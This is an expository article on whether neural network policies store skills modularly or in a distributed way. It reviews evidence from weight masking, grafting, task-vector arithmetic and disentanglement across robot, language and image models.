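# Modular or distributed storage of skills in neural network policies: the evidence from editing weights

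## What does it mean for a skill to be stored in part of a network?

A neural network policy turns an agent's observations into its next action. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a video game or a program that writes text. One policy often handles many tasks, such as opening a drawer and turning on a stove, with a single set of numbers called the network's weights. A skill's storage is modular if the skill depends on a part of the weights that someone could remove or move with little effect on other skills, and distributed if it depends on many weights that other skills also depend on. The difference affects whether an engineer can delete one unsafe behaviour from a robot, or copy a useful one into a second robot, without retraining the whole network.

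### Policies, weights and skills

A weight sets how strongly one unit of a network affects another. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a small policy that plays miniature Atari games. It has 600 inputs (a 10×10 grid with six channels for the objects on it), two hidden layers of 32 units, and 6 outputs, one for each action. Connecting every unit to every unit in the next layer takes about 20,400 weights.

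*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares each weight to a knob. A person chooses the architecture and the data or reward, and gradient descent then turns every knob a little at a time in the direction that improves the result. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines that direction. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a narrower task.

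Language models trained by reinforcement learning are also policies. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the reward might be for a correct answer. Evidence from editing language models is therefore relevant to the same question as evidence from robots.

The most studied policies of this kind for robots are vision-language-action (VLA) models. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) edit a VLA model with about 1.4 billion weights and divide it into three components. A vision-language backbone, which holds nearly nine tenths of the weights, takes in the camera images and the written instruction. A small "proprio projector" feeds in the robot's readings of its own body, such as the positions of its joints. An action head outputs movements.

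Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, count at least five senses of "skill" in robotics, one of which is a piece of program code. For questions about weights, the useful sense is the ability to complete one kind of task. This is usually measured by the closed-loop success rate, the share of full episodes that the policy completes when its own actions determine its next observations. An edit that barely changes any single movement can still make an episode fail, because a slightly wrong movement leads to an unfamiliar view, which leads to a worse movement. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that one-step error cannot show whether an edit has preserved a skill. Full episodes are slow to run, so the samples tend to be small. No successes in twenty episodes, a common result in Wang and colleagues' experiments, is still compatible with a true success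 rate of up to 16%.

### Where the idea comes from

The contrast between local and distributed storage goes back to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation uses one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many things. Each connection weight likewise helps to store many patterns, and no particular pattern has an identifiable location in the weights.

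The researchers trained a network to link the spellings of 20 words to their meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. There were enough units to give each word its own, but training did not divide them up that way. When the researchers removed one middle unit, errors typically rose slightly on several words, and no single word was lost. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

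Hinton and colleagues thought a network could be both modular and distributed. They expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A robot policy could likewise store vision and movement in separate parts of the network, while storing drawer-opening and stove-lighting across the same weights. Calling a network modular therefore requires specifying the scale.

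### Four ways to change the weights

The simplest edit is to delete chosen weights by setting them to zero. A mask is a list that marks which weights are chosen.

Another is to subtract. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, the change that fine-tuning on a task makes to the weights:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

Here θ is the list of all the weights in a network, and τ has one entry for each weight. Adding τ to the starting weights gives exactly the fine-tuned network. Subtracting a scaled copy, θ(new) = θ − λτ with λ > 0, is called negation and is meant to remove the skill. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses a variant that takes the difference between the results of two fine-tunings, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite.

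Researchers can edit a different network from the one where fine-tuning began. Wang and colleagues take a task vector from a single-skill robot policy and subtract it from a separate policy that performs ten tasks. This edit assumes that the second network stores the skill along the same direction in which the first one acquired it, which may not be true.

Transplanting, or grafting, copies a chosen subset of weights from one network into another with the same architecture. The last option is to write new values directly into the weights. This was long impractical beyond toy networks, but in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra do it to a much smaller language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and called the practice weight-space programming. Astra read the smaller model's weights and improved its mathematics by changing 0.016% of them, without gradient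 training.

### Three tests for a module

"Modular" is too vague to test as it stands. It breaks down into three claims about a candidate part of the weights, and an edit can check each of them:

- Sufficiency: the part carries the skill, so the skill still works when the rest is gone, or appears in another network that receives the part.
- Necessity: removing the part removes the skill.
- Selectivity: removing the part leaves the other skills working.

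Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, in effect ran all three on a small recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps. The network had learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The researchers froze its weights and trained a mask on the first sum alone. Each weight started with a 90% chance of being kept, and a penalty encouraged the mask to remove weights that weren't needed for the first sum.

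With only the surviving weights in place, the network got the first sum right 100% of the time and the second 1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Inverting the mask, which deletes those weights and keeps all the others, reduced accuracy on the first sum to 2% and left the second at 100%. The two skills were almost completely separated, though the case was an easy one because the two sums had separate inputs and outputs. Modularity is a matter of degree, and the separation was weaker in a feedforward network, which passes its input through once. Under the inverted mask, that network got the first sum right 20% of the time and the second 94% of the time.

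Each test can mislead on its own. The sufficiency test is the easiest to pass by accident, because the mask is itself trained. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) points out that masks can pick out well-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights, which contain no skill to find. Its control was to run the same search on untrained networks and check that the trained ones did substantially better.

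Necessity has the opposite weakness. *Superweight Surgery* reproduces a case in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, where deleting one particular weight makes the whole model collapse. That weight is necessary for every skill the model has, but it would be absurd to say that it stores any of them. A small patch to a single row of weights then recovered about 93% of the lost performance without restoring the deleted weight, so that weight was necessary only as long as the rest of the network stayed the same.

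Selectivity is the most useful criterion for distinguishing modular from distributed storage, but researchers use very different thresholds for it. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) requires a subtraction to keep at least 95% of the model's performance on a non-target task, which the paper calls a control task. Wang and colleagues, working with robots, count skills as separated when the target skill succeeds at most 20% of the time and the other skills still average at least 40%. An edit could easily meet the second threshold and fall far short of the first, so calling an edit "selective" means little without stating the threshold. Edits that fail to remove their target often spare everything else, so counting them would inflate average selectivity. Wang and colleagues recommend leaving these failed edits out.

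### Why compare with a random edit?

Any large enough change to the weights will damage a network. If a skill vanishes after an edit, the cause may be the direction of the edit or just its size. Comparing the edit with a norm-matched random edit, which changes the weights by the same total amount in a random direction, separates the two causes.

Ilharco and colleagues made this comparison with CLIP, an image classifier. The largest version started with an average accuracy of 64.8% on eight target tasks. Subtracting the matching task vectors lowered this to 19.0%, while random changes of the same size in every layer lowered it to 60.9%. Both edits lowered accuracy on ImageNet, the non-target task, from 75.5% to 72.9%. So the small loss on ImageNet is about what any change of that size would cause, and most of the loss on the target tasks comes from the direction of the change.

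A random edit is a weak baseline, though, because a random direction among hundreds of millions of weights is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to anything the network relies on. A larger effect than that of a random edit proves that a direction matters, but not that it belongs to one skill, since a direction shared by all skills would also have a larger effect. Checking the non-target skills, or comparing the edit with subtracting an unrelated task's vector at the same size, is a better test of whether the direction belongs to one skill.

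### Two networks that behave alike

Whether a skill is stored in one part of a network depends heavily on how the parts are chosen, as a small example shows. The network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden units and two outputs. Task A is to copy a to the first output, and task B is to copy b to the second. The network is linear, meaning that its units only multiply by weights and add.

In network 1, the first hidden unit carries a and the second carries b. In network 2, the hidden layer is rotated by 45 degrees:

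h₁ = (a + b)/√2, h₂ = (b − a)/√2

The output layer undoes the rotation:

output A = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = a, output B = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = b

The two networks give identical outputs for every possible input, so we can't tell them apart by their behavior. If we delete the first hidden unit in each, network 1 loses task A and keeps task B. Network 2 loses both tasks, because output A becomes (a − b)/2 and output B becomes (b − a)/2.

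Yet task A is just as removable in network 2. When a rises alone, h₁ goes up and h₂ goes down by the same amount, and that combination is task A's direction in the hidden layer. Subtract whatever part of the hidden activity lies along it, and output A falls to zero while output B still equals b. With a = 4 and b = 2, the results are:

| Edit | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, unedited | 4 | 2 |
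| Network 1, first hidden unit deleted | 0 | 2 |
| Network 2, first hidden unit deleted | 1 | −1 |
| Network 2, task A's direction removed | 0 | 2 |

The two edits to network 2 also have the same norm, because each amounts to zeroing two of the four weights that lead into the hidden layer, which are all the same size. Deleting the unit zeroes the two weights that enter h₁, and removing the direction zeroes the two that leave input a.

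That detail supports a warning from Csordás and colleagues that two tasks can share units without sharing weights. Both hidden units in network 2 serve both tasks, but each weight serves only one. If another rotated layer is added in front, however, a and b arrive already mixed, and removing task A's direction changes all four weights. Task A can still be removed without affecting task B, but no subset of those weights belongs to it. A failed deletion therefore shows that a skill does not correspond to the units or weights that were deleted, but the skill may still correspond to something else.

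Large real networks have much of the same freedom, although they are not linear. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at 4-bit precision, relies on a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that rotating the activity passed between the blocks of a transformer, the standard design for language models, need not change the output if the weights rotate to match. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the short argument. A block computes W_out σ(W_in x), where x is the incoming activity, σ is a nonlinear step, and W_in and W_out are tables of weights. If x becomes Qx, where Q is a rotation, and W_in becomes W_in Qᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, the two rotations cancel before the activity reaches σ. Replacing W_out with Q W_out then restores the rotation for the next block. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves a similar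 result for whole models and notes that such changes can generally go undetected.

The closest counterpart to the toy example is in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. Two of its weight tables act one after the other, and only their product affects the output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that any invertible change of coordinates in the first table leaves the output the same, provided the second undoes it.

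This freedom does not extend to the units inside the nonlinear step σ, because rotating them would generally change what the network computes. Single units there are therefore better candidates for natural parts, though less so under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units by using the same units for several features.

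## Can a small set of weights carry a skill into another network?

Grafting is the most direct test of whether a group of weights is sufficient for a skill. Researchers have transferred skills by copying a few thousand weights out of about 100 million, but nearly always between networks that started from the same weights.

### Grafting a few thousand weights

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues took RoBERTa-base, a language model that had already learned general English, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 13 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Fine-tuning could change almost every weight, and the researchers wanted to know how few of those changes the original model needed to do each task.

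Their mask γ has one entry for each weight. A 1 means that the graft takes the fine-tuned value, and a 0 means that it keeps the original one:

θ(graft) = γ ⊙ θ(fine-tuned) + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ(start)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An equivalent form is θ(start) + γ ⊙ τ, so a graft adds a task vector with most of its entries set to zero.

There are far too many possible masks to try them all, so the researchers searched by gradient descent. They started from a candidate mask b, which marked the 0.001% of weights that had moved furthest during fine-tuning. They then gave each weight a number p between 0 and 1 that controls how far its entry flips:

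γ = b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p

A mask entry keeps its value from b when p = 0 and switches when p = 1. Every p began near 0. Gradient descent then adjusted the p values over 100 steps to reduce errors on the task, while the original and fine-tuned weights stayed frozen. The final masks marked at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500.

With 4,096 training examples per class, every graft kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. For four of the tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted randomly chosen weights. The scores are percentages (accuracy, or the related F1 score for the last task):

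| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned graft | Random graft of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 |
| What topic is a news story about? (AG News) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 |

The 95% figure slightly overstates the grafts' effect, because the original model already had some of the skill. Random grafts a hundred times larger scored at most two points higher, so the last column is probably close to the model's score with no graft. Relative to that baseline, the learned grafts recovered between 88% and 100% of the gain from fine-tuning, which is still impressive for so few weights.

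The grafts also generalized better to new data than fully fine-tuned models did. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on SNLI, a different test of whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it, while the QNLI graft scored 80.1%. Much of what full fine-tuning changes seems specific to one dataset, and the small graft leaves most of that out.

Two further results limit what we can conclude from the grafts about storage. When the researchers set the unmarked weights to zero instead of their original values, the skill disappeared, even with masks that kept 90% of the network, so the few thousand weights are useless without the rest of RoBERTa. How compact a skill looks also depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a popular alternative, models fine-tuned on one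 task contained no small graft that worked well unless training also penalised the total movement of the weights.

Copying the weights that changed most is easier than searching for the right ones, but it worked much worse for small grafts. This matters for robots because *NestedVLA* (2026) finds that a small fraction of the entries in a VLA model's task vector accounts for most of its magnitude. That makes the task vector easy to compress, but it doesn't show that those entries carry the skill.

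### Several skills in one model

The experiment closest to the question of modular storage used a single RoBERTa model that Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on eight tasks at once. They searched for a separate mask for each task, then grafted each region into the original model and tested it on all eight tasks. Their score was the share of the multi-task model's improvement that the graft recovered:

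relative gain = (graft − original) / (multi-task model − original)

The regions overlapped little, and each mostly helped its own task and a few related ones. The region for MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, improved performance on QQP, but the QQP region did not improve performance on MRPC. Combining the regions for a group of tasks recovered around 70% of the gains on that group and on related tasks, but not on unrelated ones. Ten further steps of gradient descent on the combined mask raised this to about 80%.

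These results suggest that the network stores skills somewhat separately, since thoroughly mixed skills would be hard to divide this way. AdamW also produced separable regions here, although it had not done so with single tasks. But the separation depends partly on the search, since the regions overlapped more when every search started from the same candidate mask.

The experiment also doesn't test selectivity. The original model had never been fine-tuned on the other seven tasks, so it had little skill at them to lose. A graft that brings in one skill but not the other seven is encouraging, but it doesn't show that someone could cut that skill out of the multi-task model and leave the other seven intact.

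### Where a capability comes from and where it passes through

Later researchers have used grafts to trace capabilities to particular parts of a network. The standard tool for this had been activation patching, which copies a component's activity, rather than its weights, from one run of a network into another. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that a component's activity includes the results of everything upstream, so a component that only passes information along can look as important as the one that produced it. A weight graft changes only what the component does with its incoming activity.

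Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two methods directly. They used pairs of models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and studied instructions such as writing a reply entirely in capital letters. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) and each neuron, they copied that component's weights from the instruction-trained model into the base model. They kept the prompt the same and measured how much of the difference between the models the copy restored:

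restored share = [F(base + copied part) − F(base)] / [F(instruction-trained) − F(base)]

F measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with following the instruction. A score of 1 would mean one component closes the whole gap. The activation patching test copied the component's activity and used the same score.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but copying those heads into the base model restored little of it. The early neurons had strong effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that training probably stored the capability in the neurons and that the heads collect and route the signal. An engineer who relied on activation patching alone might therefore edit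 the heads and miss the neurons.

The neurons were only partly specific to each instruction. When Sun and colleagues copied the 2,000 early neurons they had found for one task, performance usually recovered most on that task but partly recovered on others too. They studied only six kinds of instruction, because they could not find a reliable internal direction to measure against for the others. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours even for the 3-billion-weight model, so they also used a gradient-based estimate that takes seconds. The estimate's top 1,000 neurons matched 80% of the exact list in that model, but only 49% in a 13-billion-weight model.

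### Moving an ability between specialised models

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, tried to use localisation to restore a mathematics model's science ability without losing its mathematical ability. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, is better at mathematics than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but worse at science questions in many languages.

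The researchers gave both models the same science questions and recorded the activity of every channel. A channel is one output of a weight table and has its own row of weights. For each of nine languages, they selected the 1% of channels whose activity differed most between the models. Together, the selected rows held 4.73% of the weights. They then moved those rows 40% of the way from their values in the mathematics model towards their values in the general model.

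The masked transfer raised average science accuracy from 12.3% to 16.0%, while mathematics accuracy fell from 88.2% to 87.4%. Adding the whole task vector, without a mask, raised science accuracy to 13.4%. A little fine-tuning after the transfer brought science accuracy to 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for the same fine-tuning without the transfer. Mathematics accuracy also fell less, to 85.0% rather than 81.2%.

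So the selected channels carried something useful, but it may not have been scientific ability. The transfer closed just over a quarter of the gap to the general model, which itself scored only 25.5%. Random guessing would score about 25% on the science test (GPQA), because each question has four answer choices. A model that scores 12% is probably failing to give a usable answer much of the time, and the transfer may mainly have made those failures less common.

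The channels also seem to depend more on language than on subject. The top channels for Arabic mathematics and Arabic science overlapped by 81%, while sets from different languages overlapped by 21% to 31%. When Jin and colleagues combined three specialised versions of another model, LLaMA-2-13B, their method averaged 41.8%, compared with 41.6% for adding whole task vectors.

### Why do the networks need a common ancestor?

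In all these experiments, the donor and recipient come from the same pre-trained model. *NestedVLA* likewise requires every robot skill to start from the same weights. This is because a weight's position in the network doesn't determine what it does. Hidden units acquire their functions during training, and a second training run may produce the same function in a different unit.

Reordering the hidden units never changes what a network computes, provided that each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. If P is a reordering and Pᵀ reverses it, then

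W_out σ(W_in x) = W_out Pᵀ σ(P W_in x)

The nonlinear step σ acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before σ gives the same result as reordering them after it, which is not generally true of a rotation. A layer of 32 units, like those in the miniature Atari policy, has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so two independent training runs are very unlikely to end up with the same one.

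A hidden unit that is sufficient for a task in one network can break that task in another. In network 1 from the earlier example, the first hidden unit carries a to output A and the second carries b to output B. Suppose that a second, independently trained network does the same with the units swapped. If we copy the first unit from network 1, with all its weights, into the first position in the second network, it replaces the unit that carried b. Both hidden units now carry a to output A. With a = 4 and b = 2, the outputs change from 4 and 2 to 8 and 0, so the second network fails at both tasks.

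A shared starting point largely prevents this, and units can settle into their roles early in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how the Pythia language models learn to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Early in training, the models prefer the wrong name. The researchers copied the weights of one attention head from the end of training, at step 143,000, into the same model at step 1,000 or 2,000. In three sizes of model, this head recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that full training would bring. A finished part can apparently work in a network that has barely begun training, as long as both come from the same run.

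Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, tested what happens when the networks have no common ancestor. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write programs that inspect an image classifier's weights and activity, then calculate an edit to make it cope better with noisy or low-contrast images. They could then try to improve another classifier either by copying, which adds the original weight changes unchanged, or by rerunning the program, which measures the new network and calculates a new edit for it.

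The researchers tested each of ten programs on five other classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained separately. Copying the original edits into these classifiers did nothing useful, with average changes in accuracy between −1.42 and +0.01 percentage points. Rerunning the programs to build new edits for each classifier kept between 83% and 110% of the original gains. For example, one noise program raised accuracy by 32.7 points on its own network and by an average of 28.6 on the others.

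If the classifiers differed only in the order of their units, matching the units first should have made the copied edits work. Li and colleagues matched them by their activity on 2,048 images, but the copied noise edit still gained nothing and a copied contrast edit gained only 4.2 points. The matching may have been poor, but more likely the networks had distributed the computation differently. By contrast, copying worked well between classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, where it kept 96% and 87% of the gains from rerunning. That difference is large, although these classifiers were also a different type of network, so their shared starting weights may not fully explain it.

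A failed transplant between unrelated networks is therefore weak evidence about how skills are stored. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) copied single blocks from a language model trained on simple stories into models trained on computer code, then checked how well the models' activity matched human brain recordings. Only 2 of 360 comparisons showed a reliable change. According to the paper, this result cannot show that single blocks carry nothing, because each copied block received inputs it had not been trained to process.

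### Transferring the effect instead of the weights

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid the problem by describing what fine-tuning does without mentioning weights. They worked with six families of models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. For a set of images and class names, they recorded how much fine-tuning changed each score:

D(image, name) = score after fine-tuning − score before

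This table has the same shape for every model, whatever its architecture. Tables for the same task on different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 (1 means proportional), compared with 0.23 for different tasks on the same model. So fine-tuning on a task has a partly consistent effect across models, even though the weight changes have no coordinates in common.

To transfer a skill, Park and Cho calculate a change to the recipient's last layer that reproduces the table as closely as possible. This needs unlabelled images and class names from the task, but none of the donor's weights. In each test they transferred two tasks from two different donors. Average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 79.1% on one task and to 72.6% on the other. These gains were 80% and 74% of those from using tables measured on the recipient itself. Accuracy on ImageNet, a non-target task, fell by about three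 points. Two of the eight tasks gained nothing from transfer.

Applying the donor's weight changes, at a quarter of full strength, directly to a different model with the same architecture moved accuracy by 0.02 points. Weight changes can sometimes transfer between such models if they are adapted to the recipient. GradFix, an existing method that does this using labelled examples, gained 13.7 and 16.9 points on the same pairs.

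Moving a skill this way reveals little about where it was stored in the donor network. The donors learned the skill through changes to their image encoders, but the recipients acquired it through a single layer, so changes to different parts of a network can evidently produce the same behaviour.

### What does a successful graft prove?

A successful graft shows that the copied weights are enough to produce the skill when combined with everything else in the recipient network. One of Li and colleagues' programs edited a network that translates simple commands into actions. The network could combine "walk", "look" and "run" with other words, but not "jump". Changing 257 weights raised its success on combinations with "jump" from 0% to 99.8%. The edit made the network process "jump" like the other verbs and linked the word to its own action. The skill of combining commands was already in the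 network, and the 257 weights only connected a new word to it.

Li and colleagues gave a program eight demonstrations of picking up an object and had it edit a policy that could only walk to objects. The edit raised success at picking up objects from 0% to 98.4% without affecting the policy's ability to walk to them. It added a detector for the right object and reused the policy's existing navigation. A small graft into a policy may likewise be small because the policy already has most of the skill.

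A successful graft also doesn't show that the grafted weights are necessary, since the donor may have other ways to perform the skill. One check is to graft everything except the chosen part. Nief and colleagues did this with language models that had learned invented facts about films, switching between the original and fine-tuned weights from word to word. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last word before the answer nearly restored full performance. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero, so accuracy depended on having them in at least one of the two. For some models and sentences, one place was enough. If a skill has two routes that are each sufficient, a graft of either will succeed even though the donor could lose that route and keep the skill. The earlier caution about trained masks also applies to Panigrahi and colleagues'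 grafts.

Grafting can't show whether weights are selective, meaning that the donor used them for only one skill, because a weight that helps with ten skills could be part of ten successful grafts. The only way to find out is to remove the weight from a network that has all ten skills. Jin and colleagues' recipient kept nearly all of its mathematics, which shows only that new weights can be added without displacing an old skill.

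## What does adding and subtracting task vectors show?

Task arithmetic can be used to try to remove skills as well as add them. Researchers have found that many task vectors can be added together with little harm, which shows that skills can be changed somewhat independently. This is much weaker evidence about whether the skills occupy different weights.

### From averaging networks to task arithmetic

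By 2022, several groups had found that averaging the weights of networks fine-tuned from the same starting point could produce one network that was good at all their tasks. Ilharco and colleagues developed this into a small algebra. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits, then added the task vectors together:

θ(new) = θ(start) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₈)

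They chose the scale λ by checking accuracy on held-out images. On average, adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tuned models. The best sum of all eight kept 91.2% of the accuracy of eight separate models.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also tests subtraction on a language model, GPT-2 Large. Fine-tuning the model on toxic online comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model lowered the share to 0.8% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A random weight change of the same size affected neither toxicity nor prediction.

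A skill is easy to remove if damage to other skills doesn't matter. Ilharco and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which trains a network to get the target task wrong. In the largest CLIP model, it cut accuracy on the target tasks to 3.9%, but it also cut accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 16.3%. Subtracting task vectors did far less damage, as the earlier comparison with random edits showed. However, ImageNet was the only non-target task in these tests, so they don't show that one of the eight tasks can be removed without harming the other seven. That seems unlikely for related tasks. Adding the vector for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, sometimes improves accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so subtracting it could well lower accuracy on SVHN.

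The most surprising results came from analogies. To build a vector for judging whether Yelp reviews are positive, without any labelled Yelp reviews, the researchers combined three others:

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

The "text" vectors came from training on unlabelled reviews. A medium-sized T5 language model edited this way scored 93.0% on Yelp, compared with 92.3% after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews alone and 93.4% after fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. The gain is small, but there was little room for a larger one. The result suggests that a task vector has somewhat separate parts for sentiment and for a website's style.

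### A sum of separate functions

One early explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network responds to the changes linearly. The effects of two changes would then add up automatically. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

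Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for input x with weights θ, θ₀ is the starting weights, and ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the explanation were right, the linear approximation would do about as well as the real network. With all eight task vectors added, the smallest CLIP model scored 71.4% and its linear approximation scored 57.1%, so task arithmetic must also rely on the non-linear part of the network.

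Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different condition, weight disentanglement. A network meets it if adding the task vectors, each with its own scale α, amounts to adding separate functions:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

Each of the functions g₁, g₂ and so on is zero for inputs outside its own task, and g₀ covers inputs that belong to no task. For example, if x is a photograph of a car, only the cars function contributes, so adding the vector for handwritten digits does not change the output.

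Disentanglement is a form of selectivity that applies to directions in weight space rather than groups of weights. Two task vectors can be disentangled even if both change every weight in the network, so disentanglement doesn't require skills to be stored in different places.

Real networks meet the condition only approximately. For two tasks, the disentanglement error measures the shortfall:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

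E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of task 1 and task 2. For a classifier, dist is 1 if the two networks choose different labels and 0 if they agree. If adding the second vector changes 5% of the answers on task 1, and adding the first changes 10% of those on task 2, the error is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Because the error measures agreement rather than accuracy, a network that is bad at both tasks can still have a low error.

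In CLIP the error was small near the starting weights and grew once both scales exceeded 1, which helps explain why the best scale is usually below 1. The error also depends on the fine-tuning method. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, adding eight vectors gave 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Negation cut accuracy on the target tasks to 10.9% instead of 24.0%, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The same pre-trained network can therefore learn a skill more or less separably.

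### Why isn't it enough for task vectors to be orthogonal?

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that the task vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning that τ₁ᵀτ₂ was close to zero, and speculated that this was why they could be added with so little interference. A second-order expansion shows what is missing from that explanation. Let F be anything we measure on task 1's inputs, such as one output of the network. Let g be its gradient at the starting weights, and let H be its Hessian, a table showing how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. Then

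F(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ F(θ₀) + [gᵀτ₁ + ½τ₁ᵀHτ₁] + [gᵀτ₂ + ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂] + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

The first bracket is the effect of τ₁ alone, which we want. The second is the effect of τ₂ alone, which should be zero on task 1's inputs but may not be. The last term is the cross term, which appears only when both vectors are present. Because H is multiplied between the two vectors in this term, it can be large even when τ₁ᵀτ₂ is zero.

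A network with two weights, one after the other, is enough to show this. Its output is F = u·v·x, where u and v both start at 1. Task vector τ₁ adds 1 to u, and τ₂ adds 1 to v. The vectors change different weights, so they are orthogonal.

| Edit | Output |
|---|---|
| None | x |
| τ₁ only | 2x |
| τ₂ only | 2x |
| Both, if the effects simply added | 3x |
| Both, in fact | 4x |

The extra x is the cross term. It arises because the second weight multiplies the output of the first, as later layers do with the output of earlier ones in any deep network. τ₂ also causes spillover, since on its own it doubles the output for every input.

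A related calculation makes τ₁ disappear altogether. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) expands task 1's loss, its average error, around the weights fine-tuned for task 1. The gradient there is roughly zero because training has finished. If the loss is quadratic, adding τ₂ at full strength raises it by

½τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂

where H₁ is the Hessian of task 1's loss. So the harm depends on whether τ₂ moves the weights in directions to which task 1 is sensitive, and the angle between τ₂ and τ₁ doesn't enter into it.

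Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, prove an upper limit on the harm from adding many task vectors, when their scales are positive and sum to 1:

loss after adding − loss of the fine-tuned model ≤ L·C·(1 + ε)

L limits the curvature of the loss, C limits the squared length of the task vectors, and ε measures the greatest similarity between any two of them. For perfectly orthogonal vectors, ε is zero and the limit is L·C. This is the same as the limit for the starting model with no task vectors, so orthogonality alone does not guarantee an improvement over that model. It is also weak evidence that the tasks are special in any way, since random directions are nearly orthogonal too.

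In practice, spillover may matter more than the cross term. *AdaRank* (2025) splits task vectors into components and measures how much each one changes the loss. Most of the change came from first-order effects, and less came from curvature. But the cross term isn't always negligible. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) isolates it in language models by comparing the combined model's output with a prediction built from each vector's effect on its own. The size of the interaction depended on the kind of prompt, so two vectors that look independent on one set of prompts may interfere on another. All eight of the paper's predictions about where the interaction would be larger held for new pairs of tasks.

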